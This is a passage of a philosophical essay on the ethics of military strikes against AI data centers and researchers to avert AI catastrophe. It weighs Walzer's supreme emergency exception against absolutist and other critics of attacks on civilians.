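A strike by one nuclear power on another also carries a small risk of an enormous number of deaths. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people and the strike raises the probability of war by one in 100,000, the strike causes 10,000 expected deaths. That is more than the 8,000 it prevents in expectation if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Wildeford and Delaney expect a missile attack on a data center to be even more provocative than a damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

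Hendrycks and Khoja argue that restraint could also lead to war. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. That risk should be counted, but a leader who already favours a strike is tempted to exaggerate the danger of waiting and play down the danger of retaliation. Walzer wrote of the 2003 invasion of Iraq that governments are not morally allowed to be optimistic about what a war will cost when other people bear the risks.

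Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone will see this as a dispute about numbers, and his estimates are high. If a strike lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives in expectation. Only an increase of eight percentage points in the chance of the billion-death nuclear war would cancel that benefit. Delaney notes that if making superintelligence safe is nearly impossible without a major pause, forcing a slowdown becomes imperative, even if it involves some strikes. If those were the facts, most people who allow any exceptions to civilian immunity would have to allow this one. But a 10% estimate of the total danger doesn't show that one strike would remove a tenth of it, and others have no way to check the believer's figure before he acts on it.

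### Absolutists and other critics

Anscombe held that deliberately killing the innocent is always murder, so she would have rejected the calculation whatever the numbers were. Because of Hiroshima, she opposed Oxford's decision in 1956 to give Truman an honorary degree. Critics say her position would "let justice be done though the heavens fall", a description that comes from the philosopher Brian Orend. *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (Bellamy, 2004) reports this description and defends civilian immunity against it, partly by arguing that military necessity can never require attacks on civilians, because sound strategy directs force against the enemy's military.

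That is plausible for the bombing of German cities, which was meant to break civilian morale and did not. It is less convincing for AI, because destroying the computers would stop the training run directly, whoever owned them. Absolutists probably have to admit that following their rule could, in some possible case, lead to everyone's death. But they can still argue that governments will believe they face such a case far more often than they do.

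The history of Walzer's own example supports them. He thinks Britain's emergency ended in 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were both fighting Germany and there were other ways to win. Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that, and he calls the policy the crucial precedent for the firebombing of Tokyo and for Hiroshima. *The supreme emergency exception* (Nathanson, 2012) argues that the exception weakens an otherwise strong prohibition. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends it as "tightly cabined". The exception is narrow on paper, but British leaders did not stop the bombing when its conditions no longer held. An AI emergency would be even harder to end, because Germany could surrender, but knowledge of how to train models will remain. A government could therefore go on claiming the exception for decades.

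Rivals could also claim a supreme emergency exception to civilian immunity. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron asks whether the exception would be equally available to our enemies. A state behind in AI could say that it faces domination, and the leading state could say that it faces a devastating attack on its infrastructure. If both are sincere, each may think it is entitled to kill the other's civilians.

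Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (2011), finds Walzer's exception too vague and proposes a much narrower one. He considers deliberately killing civilians "almost absolutely wrong" and makes an exception only for a moral disaster, such as the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. He does not think even the British bombing can be justified. If there is to be an exception at all, his suits AI better than Walzer's because it would cover a proven threat of extinction but not the fear of losing a race for power.

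### Machines and people

A government that met every condition would still have to choose a target. British crews bombed cities because they could not hit factories, and on Walzer's account they would have had no excuse if they had been able to hit the factories. The emergency therefore does not justify targeting the people who work with the computers if the attacker can destroy the computers themselves. Killing researchers would also remove less of the danger, because others could finish training the model.

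It also matters whether the attacker intends the deaths. Someone who shoots a researcher at home intends to kill, while someone who destroys computers with a missile may foresee the technicians' deaths only as a side effect. Anscombe's absolute prohibition covers killing the researcher but not every death that an attacker foresees. McMahan and Frowe would require a larger benefit to justify the researcher's death than the technicians'. Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, warns against relying too heavily on this difference. He argues that leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have reason to do something they know will kill innocent people, even if they don't intend the deaths. This seems right about the hospital patients, who die whether or not anyone aimed at them. A government should not consider bombing the data center easy to justify merely because it wants to destroy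 only the machines.

But Walzer's exception gives researchers no special protection. Suppose a state trains its model in a bunker that no weapon can reach, and only three engineers can start the final run. If a foreign government knew that the run would kill everyone, that no copy existed elsewhere, and that nobody could capture or persuade the engineers, killing them might be the only way to prevent the catastrophe. Absolutists would still refuse, but the killing would meet Walzer's conditions. Nobody has shown that any real project is like this.

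The exception does not depend on what the victims have done, so its conditions would also be met if the government could stop the engineers only by killing one of their children. People who would allow killing the engineers but not the child are relying on the engineers' responsibility for the run. They therefore need evidence that the engineers are liable to attack, and the scale of the danger is not evidence of that.
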